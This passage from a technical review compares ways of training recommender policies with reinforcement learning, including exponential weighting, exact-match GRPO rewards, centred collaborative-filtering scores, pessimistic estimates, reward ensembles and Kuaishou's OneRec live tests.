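The advantage over linear weighting was far larger on Netflix, and the paper does not explain why. The reward scale may be the reason, since moving its zero point changes linear weights but not exponential ones. Outsiders cannot check this without the Netflix rewards.

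The test also suits the method, because it counts only highly rated items, which the weights emphasise. Plain imitation is trained partly to predict choices that the test doesn't count. The results are good evidence that weighting helps a recommender find items that users will choose and rate highly, which was the aim, but the public datasets can't show how users would respond to the new recommendations.

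### How much the guarantee guarantees

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that if every recorded reward were exactly right, the reweighted policy would be at least as good as the logging policy for every history. Reweighting moves probability from items below some reward threshold to items above it, so the average reward cannot fall.

For noisy rewards they assume that each recorded reward equals the true one plus an error. The errors are independent across items, average zero and are rarely much larger than σ. (The technical condition is that they are σ-sub-Gaussian.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true average reward then falls short of the logging policy's by at most

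2σ√(2 log(2|A|/δ))

where |A| is the number of items in the catalogue. The proof takes half of this quantity, ε = σ√(2 log(2|A|/δ)), which is large enough that with probability 1 − δ no item's error exceeds it. Judged by the noisy rewards, the new policy is at least as good as the old one, because it maximises those rewards minus a penalty that is zero for the old policy. Going from noisy to true rewards can cost up to ε for each of the two policies, hence 2ε.

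On MovieLens 1M, with 3,706 films, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of about 9.8 stars. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so no policy could lose more than 4 stars, and the guarantee rules out nothing. A σ of 1 seems reasonable, because predicting each film's average rating leaves a typical error of 0.96 stars on this dataset, although part of that error is difference in taste rather than noise. σ would have to be about 0.05 to bring the bound down to half a star.

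The bound is too large to be useful even for the smaller catalogue. The paper describes it as informative even for large catalogues because it grows only with the square root of a logarithm, but slow growth only keeps the bound from getting much larger. For Amazon Books, which has 188 times as many items, it is 11.7.

The theorem also assumes that the policy has a noisy reward for every item in the catalogue, but each user has rated only a small part of it. In the algorithm, the network generalises to the unrated items, and the theorem does not cover the errors it makes there.

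A second bound does depend on the temperature, λ. For true rewards between 0 and R, the loss is at most R · (e^(2ε/λ) − 1). Keeping this bound within half a star on MovieLens 1M, where R = 5, would require λ to be at least 102. At that temperature a 5-star choice counts only 2% more than a 3-star one, so the method would be almost plain imitation. Accuracy peaked at temperatures more than a hundred times lower. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum temperature from this bound "can be significantly loose" and recommend choosing λ by validation. The theory gives a reason to expect an intermediate λ to work best, since a low temperature amplifies noise and a high one leaves the rewards with almost no effect, but the value has to be found by experiment.

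### Rewarding an exact match

Tan et al. and Kong et al. use an exact-match reward, so a policy can raise its score only by generating the recorded choice more often. Exponential weighting is a form of imitation, which raises the probability of the right item without singling out any wrong ones. GRPO also corrects the policy's own mistakes by lowering the probability of the wrong items that the current policy is most likely to generate.

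For a group to be useful, the policy has to produce valid and different items. A language model asked for product titles will invent some, and asked sixteen times it will repeat the most probable ones, because the catalogue is small compared with everything it could write. Constrained beam search deals with both problems. At each step, a lookup table lists the tokens that can continue at least one real title, and the model sets the probability of all others to practically zero. The search keeps the sixteen most probable partial titles, extends each by one token, keeps the sixteen most probable results, and repeats until it has sixteen different, complete titles.

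Tan and colleagues compared beam search with ordinary sampling and with generating 24 items and keeping a varied set of 16, using the plain exact-match reward for all three. On Amazon's Industrial category, NDCG@10 was 0.1044 for ordinary sampling, 0.1122 for the varied set, and 0.1220 for beam search. On Toys, beam search beat ordinary sampling by 47%.

### The ranking penalty

The ranking penalty is larger for wrong items to which the policy gave a higher probability. A wrong item in position k of the policy's ranking gets a raw penalty of 1/log(k + 1), and dividing by the total makes the penalties in a group add up to one. The item the user chose gets no penalty.

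Suppose a policy generates four products for a user who bought the second one.

| Position | Item | Rule only | Advantage | Rule plus penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.88 |
| 2 | Bought | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.70 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.38 |

The bought item gets nearly the same push either way, but the first product is now pushed down twice as hard as the third, so the policy learns faster to put the bought item above the first product.

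If the group does not contain the bought item, the published formula would still produce unequal rewards. Four wrong items would get advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95, and training would favour the least likely of them for no good reason. The code that Kong and colleagues released avoids this by giving every item in such a group a reward of zero, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*.

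Tan and colleagues found that the penalty raised NDCG@10 by only 3% on Industrial and 4% on Toys, much less than changing the sampling method did. A later result may count against the penalty. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained several recommenders from the same starting point on three other Amazon categories. GRPO with the exact-match reward alone beat their version of MiniOneRec on 16 of 18 measures. MiniOneRec normally includes the ranking penalty, but the paper states that all the methods in this comparison used the same reward function, so it's unclear whether the penalty explains the result.

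The overall method does better than imitation in most tests. With larger language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, its HR@10 on Industrial was 13% to 17% higher than that of D³, which is trained by imitation. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, training directly from the base language model gave an NDCG@10 of 0.0210, below D³'s 0.0249, but starting with an imitation stage raised it to 0.0265. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the language model had seen little text about local businesses. On the two Amazon datasets, the imitation stage made the final results worse, so the best starting point seems to depend on the data.

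Kong and colleagues report a similar gain for MiniOneRec on Industrial, where NDCG@10 reached 0.1167 against 0.1082 for D³. On Amazon's Office category, MiniOneRec's HR@10 matched D³'s.

### Errors in the record

Exponential weighting uses no learned reward model, so it avoids the errors such a model would make. Chidambaram and colleagues call it "immune to reward hacking", which is true only in this sense. The recorded reward is still a stand-in for what the user values. If the reward is watch time, a gripping film that viewers later regret watching gets a high weight. The guarantee assumes errors that average zero, but clickbait pushes the reward in the same direction every time, and more data will not remove that error.

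The exact-match reward is more exposed to over-optimisation because it ignores ratings. In the three-film example, half of the users chose the thriller next, so a policy that always recommends it gets an average reward of 0.5, the highest possible. That policy's true rating is 2.0 stars, compared with 2.7 for plain imitation, which recommends the thriller only half the time. The small KL coefficient that Tan and colleagues use would barely restrain the policy. The difference would be smaller in a service that shows a ranked list, since imitation also puts the thriller first. Engineers could reduce the problem by giving the reward only when the user rated the chosen item highly, but then fewer records would produce any reward.

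Exponential weighting has its own bias, towards films whose ratings vary more. Suppose half of one film's viewers give it 5 stars and half give it 3, while everyone gives a second film 4. The averages are equal, but exp(r/λ) rises so steeply that the 5s outweigh the 3s. On average, a viewing of the first film counts 1.5 times as much as a viewing of the second at λ = 1, and 3.8 times as much at λ = 0.5. This does little harm if the split reflects taste and the network can predict from users' histories who belongs to which half. If the split reflects mood or carelessness, the method favours the first film only because its ratings are noisy.

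The best reply to these objections is that the errors in a record do not change once training starts. A policy trained on recorded feedback can only amplify those errors, whereas one trained against a reward model can keep searching the whole catalogue for the items that the model overrates most. The amplified errors may do serious damage, as with the thriller, but engineers can look for them by inspecting the records with the highest weights.

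### Items outside the record

Neither method learns the value of an item that users have not encountered. In the formula for q, an item with zero probability under the logging policy keeps zero probability at any temperature λ. Rarely chosen items also need a large rating advantage to rank above popular ones, unless λ is low. A one-star advantage offsets a 2.7-fold difference in popularity at λ = 1 and a 7.4-fold difference at λ = 0.5. A 5-star book that people chose a hundredth as often as a 4-star bestseller would rank above it only at a λ below about 0.22, well under the range where accuracy peaked.

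In practice a network gives every item some probability, based on what people with similar histories did with similar items. To test how well this generalises, Kong and colleagues trained a policy on industrial products by reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage, and then had it recommend office products, a category it had never seen. It reached an HR@10 of 0.0892, compared with 0.0733 for a language model without the training and 0.1019 for a conventional recommender trained on office data. So training on recorded choices can carry over to new items, at least for predicting purchases. The test did not measure whether buyers liked what they bought.

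Chidambaram and colleagues' case against learned rewards applies only to large catalogues with sparse feedback. They expect PPO or DPO to do better where a reward model can reasonably score most items a user has not tried, or where users have compared pairs covering most of the catalogue.

### When almost every reward is zero

Under the exact-match reward, the policy learns nothing from a group with no match, a weakness that exponential weighting does not share. Such groups are common, since even the finished policy of Tan and colleagues put the right product in its top ten for only 17% of Industrial test users. In the unaided training runs of Zhang and colleagues, more than 70% of examples produced a group with no match, and the share was still 55% on one dataset and 63% on another when training ended.

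*ReCast* (2026) describes two further problems. When a group contains exactly one hit, the whole update depends on one item that the policy may have produced by luck. Near misses also get no reward, so when the target is a work glove, the same kind of glove from another brand scores zero, just as a soldering iron does.

*Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* gives another reason why reinforcement learning may help little here, even with a better reward. A recommender that writes a three-part item code makes only three choices, and imitation has already trained each of them directly. By contrast, a language model solving a mathematics problem makes hundreds of intermediate choices, and a reward for the final answer can reshape all of them. The researchers' GRPO runs were flat, and they advise against the method in this setting until the reward is less sparse.

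Zhang and colleagues make it easier for the policy to generate the right item during training. Each item has a four-part code that runs from broad to specific, and a policy that gets the first part wrong has almost no chance of producing the right item. Before reinforcement learning starts, they run the imitation-trained model sixteen times on every training example. If all sixteen attempts miss, they reveal the first part of the correct code, then the second and third if necessary, until one attempt succeeds. During training, GRPO applies only to the parts that the policy generated, and a small imitation term applies to the revealed parts. No parts are revealed when the model makes recommendations to users.

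The hints cut the share of useless groups at the end of training to 12% and 17%. Accuracy near the top of the list hardly changed. Compared with the exact-match reward alone, NDCG@10 fell by 1.6% on musical instruments and rose by 0.4% on art supplies and 2.8% on video games. The HR@50 figures show that the benefit was further down the list.

| Method | Instruments | Arts | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
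| Imitation only | 0.1844 | 0.1941 | 0.1998 |
| Exact-match reward | 0.1681 | 0.1906 | 0.1815 |
| Exact-match reward with hints | 0.1985 | 0.2006 | 0.2012 |

Without hints, reinforcement learning lowered HR@50 relative to imitation on all three datasets, although it raised NDCG@10 by 8% to 17%. This is probably because beam search supplies only the sixteen items the policy already ranks highest, so training improves the order of those items but does nothing to keep good items further down from falling.

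Other researchers add correct answers to the group. *Efficient Generative Retrieval for E-commerce Search with Semantic Cluster IDs* (2026) describes a product search system that inserts some of the items users clicked or saw into each group, as if the policy had generated them. The reward is 1 for an item the user bought or clicked, 0.5 for one the user only saw, and 0.1 for any other valid item. This gives the policy something to learn from every search. However, a click gets the same reward as a purchase, so clickbait gets the full reward, and the 0.5 for displayed items trains the policy to copy the system that displayed them.

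*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) fills in the missing rewards with DIN, a trained ranking model. DIN ranks the candidates in each group, and the top K count as correct. K = 5 was best or nearly best on all three datasets. With ordinary GRPO on the Toys data, HR@10 rose from 0.0599 to 0.0637 as K increased, then fell to 0.0548. Using DIN solves the sparsity problem but gives up the principle behind the exact-match reward, because a learned model once again determines which items get credit.

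## Second position: keep the learned reward and correct it

A policy can learn from a collaborative-filtering score even when a group has no match, because all sixteen items receive scores, and the scores differ from user to user. This is the argument for keeping a learned reward, provided engineers can find and remove its faults. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one fault to the part of the score that is the same for every user.

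### An item's average and a user's deviation from it

Let r(u, i) be the score of item i for user u. Li and colleagues write it as

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

where m(i) is the item's average score over many users' histories, and ε(u, i) is the difference between this user's score and that average. Suppose there are two users and three items.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
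| User 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Item mean | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| User 1 after subtracting the mean | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| User 2 after subtracting the mean | 0 | −2 | 2 |

A policy that ignores the user does best by always showing A, which earns 4. Showing B to user 1 and C to user 2 earns 5, so personalisation adds only one point. After the subtraction, a policy that ignores the user earns an average of zero whatever it shows, and the personalised policy earns 2.

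Personalisation scores highest under both rewards, so a policy that fully maximised the raw score would not recommend A to everyone. But training on the raw score could still favour A early on. If the policy starts by giving the three items equal probability, the average score is 3.33 for each user. The advantages of A, B and C are then 0.67, 1.67 and −2.33 for user 1, and 0.67, −2.33 and 1.67 for user 2. Averaged over both users, they are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Because users share the network's parameters, any parameter that raises an item's probability for everyone is pushed towards favouring A. Subtracting each item's mean score across users reduces that common push to zero for all three items.

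Li and colleagues call this subtraction per-item centring. Before reinforcement learning starts, they score the whole catalogue for 4,000 training histories and average the results for each item. A second correction, per-item standardisation, also divides by the spread of the item's scores:

r_std(u, i) = (r(u, i) − m(i)) / max(σ(i), s₀)

Here σ(i) is the standard deviation of the item's scores over the same histories. The floor s₀, set at the tenth percentile of σ across the catalogue, prevents a very small σ from inflating the reward. We divide because items with widely varying scores produce the largest deviations. If one item is 2 points above its mean with a σ of 4, and another is 1.5 above with a σ of 1, centring alone favours the first. Standardisation gives rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, favouring the second because this user's interest in it is more unusual.

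Standardising by user instead of by item does not have the same effect. Li and colleagues tried a version from HiLaR, another training method, that standardises each user's scores over the catalogue and clips them at three standard deviations. Because GRPO already rescales the scores within each group, shifting or rescaling all of one user's scores has practically no effect. Only the clipping affects training, and it hides differences among the user's highest-scoring items.

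### Fewer items in first place

Li and colleagues tested the corrections on two Amazon categories, Beauty (7,819 items and 15,750 test users) and Sports and Outdoors (10,052 items and 19,679 test users). The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters, already trained to imitate users' choices. It took up to twenty earlier items as input and generated an identifier for the next one. The identifier was either a semantic ID, a four-part code whose first three parts were derived from the item's description, or an atomic ID, a single token unique to the item.

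A frozen SASRec model supplied the scores. Each run used 400 steps of GRPO with sixteen items per group and was repeated with three random seeds. Variety is the number of different items the policy ranked first across all test users. In this table the exact-match reward includes the ranking penalty, and "item means only" is a policy trained on m(i) alone.

| Reward | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
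|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 840 | 857 | 463 |
| Exact match | 1,659 | 788 | 953 | 406 |
| Raw SASRec score | 837 | 169 | 544 | 168 |
| Item means only | 32 | 15 | 346 | 130 |
| Centred | 1,830 | 699 | 829 | 266 |
| Standardised | 1,915 | 1,652 | 874 | 366 |

Training on the raw score cut the count by 36% to 80%. Li and colleagues treat a fall of 30% or more as exposure collapse, so all four settings qualify. SASRec itself covers a wider range of items when it ranks the catalogue directly for the same users, putting 3,407 different items first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports.

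Both corrections gave more variety than the raw score in every setting. Standardisation increased variety more than centring on Sports with semantic IDs, where nearly ten times as many different items were ranked first as with the raw score. One reason may be that centring still favours items whose scores vary widely. In that setting, the average first-ranked item was at the 75th percentile of the catalogue for σ before reinforcement learning. It rose to the 91st after training on the raw score and the 86th with centring, but fell to the 71st with standardisation.

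The corrections did not always restore the policy's initial variety. On Sports with atomic IDs, centring left 266 distinct first-ranked items, down from 463 at the start. This 43% fall still counts as collapse under the 30% rule. Standardisation left 366 items.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they took scores from three conventional recommenders other than SASRec. With all four models in all four settings, the raw score reduced variety and both corrections increased it again. Estimating the item means takes few histories. On Beauty with semantic IDs, 1,823 different items were ranked first when the means came from 500 histories, compared with 1,830 when they came from 4,000.

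### What the corrections cost in accuracy

HR@10 moved much less than variety did.

| HR@10 | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0851 | 0.0473 | 0.0899 | 0.0487 |
| Exact match | 0.0876 | 0.0495 | 0.0925 | 0.0501 |
| Raw SASRec score | 0.0843 | 0.0418 | 0.0888 | 0.0496 |
| Item means only | 0.0318 | 0.0306 | 0.0816 | 0.0440 |
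| Centred | 0.0813 | 0.0433 | 0.0904 | 0.0506 |
| Standardised | 0.0818 | 0.0464 | 0.0903 | 0.0513 |

With semantic IDs, both corrected rewards left accuracy below that of the starting checkpoint, while the exact-match reward raised it. On Beauty, the starting checkpoint had about 1,340 hits. Centring lost about 60 and the exact-match reward gained about 40. The comparison is not quite fair, because the exact-match run used a learning rate more than three times as high. With atomic IDs, where the learning rates were equal, the corrected rewards finished slightly above the starting checkpoint on both HR@10 and NDCG@10. On Sports, they also slightly beat the exact-match reward.

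These averages hide a large shift between users. Li and colleagues looked separately at users whose next item fell between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the catalogue by popularity. This is how HR@10 changed for these users relative to the starting policy.

| Reward | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SASRec score | −9% | −56% | −28% | −47% |
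| Centred | +13% | −7% | −6% | −33% |
| Standardised | +16% | +21% | −2% | −21% |

On Sports with semantic IDs, training on the raw score cut hits among these 7,563 users from about 93 to 41. On Beauty with atomic IDs, these users lost more than a quarter of their hits, but overall HR@10 fell by only 1%, too little to reveal the loss.

The corrections helped users with less popular tastes, but on Beauty they made recommendations less accurate for people who went on to buy a bestseller. With semantic IDs, HR@10 for that group was 0.1556 after training on the raw score and 0.1416 after standardisation.

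Centring inherently causes some loss of this kind. SASRec is trained to predict the next item, so its score is roughly the logarithm of the item's probability plus a constant for each user. Subtracting the item's mean leaves the logarithm of the ratio between this user's probability of choosing the item and the usual probability. Suppose a bestseller usually has a 4% chance of being bought, and this user has a 5% chance of buying it. Its centred reward is log 1.25, or 0.22. For a niche product whose chance rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the reward is log 10, or 2.30. The niche product's reward is about ten times as large, although the user is fifty times more likely to buy the bestseller.

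A milder correction avoids much of the loss. Subtracting half the item mean on Beauty with semantic IDs gave an HR@10 of 0.0850 and 1,349 first-ranked items, almost the same as the starting policy. A simple penalty on popular items did about as well, with 0.0852 and 1,377. But the exact-match reward improved both figures in the same setting, so a correction that only returns the policy to where it started gives little reason to use the learned reward.

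The results with two larger language models are more encouraging. On Beauty with semantic IDs, a Llama model with a billion parameters started with an HR@10 of 0.0811 and 955 first-ranked items. Training on the raw score raised HR@10 to 0.0821 but cut the number of first-ranked items to 560, while standardising the score raised them to 0.0829 and 1,173. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters also improved on both measures with either correction. Li and colleagues did not report results for the exact-match reward with these models, so that reward may have done better still.

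More variety can also greatly reduce accuracy. On Sports with semantic IDs, scores from a two-tower model, which represents the user and the item separately and compares them, gave an HR@10 of 0.0475 and ranked 412 different items first. Standardising those scores raised the count to 3,079 but cut HR@10 by 17%, to 0.0392. The count alone is a poor measure of quality, since random recommendations would make it very high.

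### How far the diagnosis goes

Li and colleagues changed the reward directly, so their evidence for the role of item means is stronger than a correlation. On Beauty with semantic IDs, 358 different items ranked first when they doubled the mean, 837 with the raw score, 1,349 when they subtracted half the mean, and 1,830 when they subtracted all of it. The count also rose at every step in the other three settings. But using a random reward or raising the KL coefficient tenfold barely changed the variety.

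A few items account for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues corrected only the 1% of items with the highest means (79 items on Beauty and 101 on Sports), they recovered between 27% and 44% of the variety that full centring recovers. Correcting the top half recovered at least 91%. High-mean items are often popular, but popularity explains just 38% of the variation in item means on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

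These experiments do not show how much of the original collapse the item means caused. In the hardest case, Sports with atomic IDs, training on the raw score removed 295 of the 463 first-ranked items. Centring recovered 98 of them and standardisation recovered 198. Something else must have contributed there, and the spread of the scores is the obvious candidate.

It is still unclear why the policy picks up an item's general appeal more readily than a user's particular taste. The common push in the two-user example is one possible explanation, but Li and colleagues did not test it. They did find that the timing of the subtraction matters. On Beauty with atomic IDs, subtracting three-quarters of the mean throughout training recovered 78% of the variety gained by full centring. Phasing the subtraction in over the first 200 steps recovered only 41%, although the average amount subtracted was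 the same. This fits the idea that the policy moves towards generally high-scoring items early and does not easily move back.

The diagnosis also does not explain all the accuracy losses that other teams reported. Using the raw SASRec score reduced HR@10 by at most 12% in these runs. Tan and colleagues found much larger deficits with SASRec scores, but Li and colleagues did not repeat Tan's set-up. Chidambaram and colleagues used predicted ratings, not collaborative-filtering scores, and an item's average rating contains information about quality that is worth keeping.

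### Scores that rest on too little data

Centring assumes that a user's deviation from the average is meaningful. If the reward model has seen very little feedback on an item, both the average and the deviation may be wrong. In the three-film example, the comedy's predicted 5 stars was based on feedback from two viewers.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a reward model trained on comparisons can fail badly when some options are rarely compared. Take three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the reward that best fits the data is infinitely higher for the third option than for the first, because no other comparison contradicts that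 result. A policy that maximises this reward always picks the third option and gets a true reward of 0.

In a larger catalogue, at least one worse option is almost certain to win its only comparison against the best. With ten such options, the chance would be about 96%. Zhu and colleagues propose replacing the hard labels with soft ones. After each pass through the data, they move every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. The model still learns roughly the right preference for pairs with many comparisons, while a single comparison has little influence.

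Another remedy is to keep the estimates but choose cautiously between them. Whoever picks the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, counter it by ranking items on a low estimate of their reward:

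low estimate = predicted reward − z · s

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction and z sets the degree of caution. Their reward model is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, for which s has an exact formula. In the standard version,

s² = σ² · xᵀ(XᵀX + cI)⁻¹x

Here x describes the user and item, X holds the same description for every past recommendation, σ² is the variance of the noise in a single response, and c is the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, where the model keeps a separate estimate for each item, the formula reduces to σ²/(n + c) for an item shown n times.

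Suppose one item got 80 clicks in 4,000 displays and another got 1 click in 20. With c = 1 and σ = 0.14, the predicted click rates are 2.0% and 4.8%, so the usual rule picks the second item. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. At z = 1.28, which corresponds to the tenth percentile, the low estimates are 1.7% and 0.9%, so the first item ranks higher.

Jeunen and Goethals tested this in RecoGym, a simulator of online shoppers, because the true click probabilities are known in a simulator. Each simulated live test used 10,000 users and about 800,000 recommendations per policy. With 250 items and data from a system that never explored at random, the usual rule achieved a click rate of 1.6%, which its reward model had overestimated by a factor of 3.25. The cautious rule removed the average overestimate and raised the click rate by 28%. Lowering every prediction by the same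 amount could also have removed the overestimate, but without changing the recommendations.

The gain depended on uneven data. When the earlier system had picked items uniformly at random, all the predictions were about equally uncertain, so caution hardly changed the ranking or the click rate. Jeunen and Goethals also note that their results apply best to small sets of options, such as the rows of a homepage, while real catalogues may hold hundreds of thousands of items.

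Theory offers qualified support for pessimism. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) lists several desirable properties of pessimistic rules, including protection from the optimiser's curse, but notes that a pure justification from statistical decision theory is still missing. It also cites a result that pessimism does better when the value of the best choice is easier to predict. A pessimistic recommender should therefore work better for users whose best items already have plenty of feedback than for users who would most enjoy something obscure.

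Popular items usually have the most feedback, so subtracting z · s lowers their rewards least. Pessimism may therefore work against centring. A pessimistic reward could reduce the number of overrated obscure items while deepening exposure collapse. Jeunen and Goethals' largest simulated catalogue is too small to provide much evidence on this.

### Several reward models instead of one

Most neural networks have no exact formula for uncertainty. A common substitute is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests three ways of combining k language-model rewards R₁ to R_k:

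mean: R̄(a) = (1/k) Σ Rⱼ(a)

worst case: min Rⱼ(a)

uncertainty-weighted: R̄(a) − w · (1/k) Σ (Rⱼ(a) − R̄(a))²

The third formula subtracts the variance of the predictions, multiplied by a weight w, from their mean. Suppose five models predict 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2 stars for the comedy and all five predict 4 for the documentary. The comedy's mean is 3.6, its worst case is 2, and its uncertainty-weighted reward at w = 0.5 is 2.68. The documentary gets 4 from every formula, so a policy trained on any of them would choose it, while a policy trained on the first model alone would choose the comedy.

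Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, but reversed a quarter of the training labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards showed no over-optimisation. Using the plain mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one very high prediction can still pull the mean up. Final gold scores were higher than with single models by up to about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones.

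Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. The two cautious rewards reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL coefficient of 0.01. Stopping it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. If all five models learn from the same two comedy fans, all five may predict 5 stars, and none of the formulas will lower the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of later work that such correlated errors can persist in ensembles. This weakness is serious for recommenders because the models would usually share the same gaps in the record. Training five SASRec models with different seeds would probably not remove high item means, because popular items would tend to score well in all five.

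### Limiting how much a high score can earn

Fu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how much the policy gains from a high score. They argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are the least trustworthy. Their method passes the score through the logistic function:

r_shaped = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to the reference answer. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the two answers score the same, which is roughly where training begins.

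They trained a two-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO and used another language model to compare its answers with those of the imitation-trained version. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% with the raw reward and 70.8% with the shaped reward. Averaging the weights of five reward models, a method related to the ensemble, gave 60.7%, and rescaling the reward between its lowest and highest values so far gave 67.0%.

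Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average gave a win rate of 0%. This is probably because the permitted range moves up as scores rise, so the policy can keep gaining from higher scores.

In further tests, the shaped reward prevented collapse in PPO runs on three of four language models. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse even with the raw reward. Fu and colleagues report that shaping had only a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so exactly when engineers stop training matters less. The effect was also smaller under GRPO. The researchers believe that shaping helps largely by making PPO's value function easier to train, and GRPO has no value function.

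That is a reason to expect less from shaping in recommenders trained with GRPO on SASRec scores. Predicted ratings raise a different problem because their range is already narrow. In Chidambaram and colleagues' MovieLens 1M run, PPO raised the average predicted rating from 3.87 to 4.48. With 3.87 as r_ref, the slope of the logistic function would have fallen by only about 9% over that range, so the incentive to raise predictions further would have stayed nearly as strong.

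The logistic function also never changes the order of the items. In the three-film example, with r_ref set to the imitating policy's average predicted rating of 3.2, the thriller, documentary and comedy get shaped rewards of 0.23, 0.69 and 0.86. The comedy's lead over the documentary was half as large as the documentary's lead over the thriller, and is now a little over a third as large. The policy would therefore put relatively more weight on avoiding the thriller, where the model is right, and less on choosing the comedy, where it is wrong. With a small enough KL coefficient, it would still recommend the comedy to everyone.

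## Third position: use a learned reward in production and judge it by live tests

Gao and colleagues used a gold model to measure true quality because human judgements are expensive. A large recommender service can check quality more cheaply by giving a new policy to a few per cent of its users for a week, keeping a comparable group on the old one, and seeing which group watches or buys more. Engineers who hold the third position expect a learned reward to contain errors, but think it can be worth using even if it is wrong about many items. They train on it and let live tests decide whether the new policy replaces the old.

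The most detailed evidence comes from Kuaishou, whose short-video apps have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes training a generative recommender on a learned reward and reports gains in live tests. Two months later, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) presented a successor that learns from users' own responses instead.

### How OneRec learns and uses its reward

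A user can respond to a video by watching most of it, liking it, commenting on it or following its creator. Recommender teams often predict the probability of each response and add up the predictions using hand-set weights. Kuaishou replaced this sum with a P-Score (preference score), which comes from a neural network with a branch for each response. A final layer combines the output of the branches with descriptions of the user and the video, and produces a single number p between 0 and 1. It learns by minimising

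−Σ wₓ · [yₓ · log p + (1 − yₓ) · log(1 − p)]

where yₓ is 1 if the user gave response x and 0 otherwise, and wₓ is the weight of that response. The engineers adjust the weights until p predicts every response better.

They argue that a learned score suits individual users better than a fixed sum does. The formula supports this only in part. If a user would give each response to a video with probability pₓ, the loss is lowest at

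p = Σ wₓpₓ / Σ wₓ

which is itself a weighted average, with the same weights for everyone. Suppose video A has a 60% chance of a long view and a 2% chance of a like, while video B has 50% and 5%. With equal weights, the ideal P-Scores are 0.310 and 0.275, so A gets the higher reward. If a like counts five times as much as a long view, they are 0.117 and 0.125, and B gets the higher reward. The company still has to decide how many views a like is worth.

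OneRec trains continuously on incoming data, using imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time. For imitation, it discards the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time and learns to imitate the rest. For reinforcement learning, it picks 1% of the users in those data, generates 512 video recommendations for each, and scores every video with the reward model. It then uses a version of GRPO, modified to prevent unstable updates, to make the high-scoring videos more likely.

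Kuaishou removed the KL penalty from this objective and relies on the imitation loss to keep the policy stable. The imitation loss keeps the policy close to what users have recently watched, which changes as new data arrive, whereas the KL penalty in the standard formula keeps it close to a frozen reference policy.

### Live results from two rewards

Adding the P-Score reward raised watch time by 0.21% on the main Kuaishou app and 0.71% on Kuaishou Lite. App time rose by 0.26% and 0.22% respectively, and videos viewed by 0.17% and 0.35%. These changes are small, but Kuaishou considers a 0.1% change in app time statistically significant.

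Before choosing P-Score, the engineers tuned their method with a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user would view a video. In one comparison, watch time was 5.4% to 6.2% higher than under Kuaishou's old recommender, but users viewed 13.5% to 13.9% fewer videos, so the average viewing lasted about 22% longer. The policy appears to have exploited its reward by promoting videos that people watch for longer.

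However, reinforcement learning did not cause most of the fall in views. OneRec had already reduced views by as much as 15.5% without it, depending on how many candidate videos it generated for each request. The table shows the additional effect of reinforcement learning. Its percentages are calculated from the published raw results because two of the relative changes printed in the report do not match them.

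| Candidates per request | Predicted viewing | Time in app | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | +8.1% | +0.49% | +1.5% | −5.9% |
| 128 | +6.6% | +0.38% | +0.6% | −2.6% |
| 512 | +2.0% | +0.09% | −0.4% | +2.0% |

Reinforcement learning increased watch time but reduced views with 32 or 128 candidates, while with 512, the number Kuaishou uses in production, it increased views and reduced watch time. P-Score raised both measures on both apps, which suggests that a reward built from several responses is safer than one built from viewing alone. But the engineers did not publish a test that changed only the reward, so other settings may explain part of the difference.

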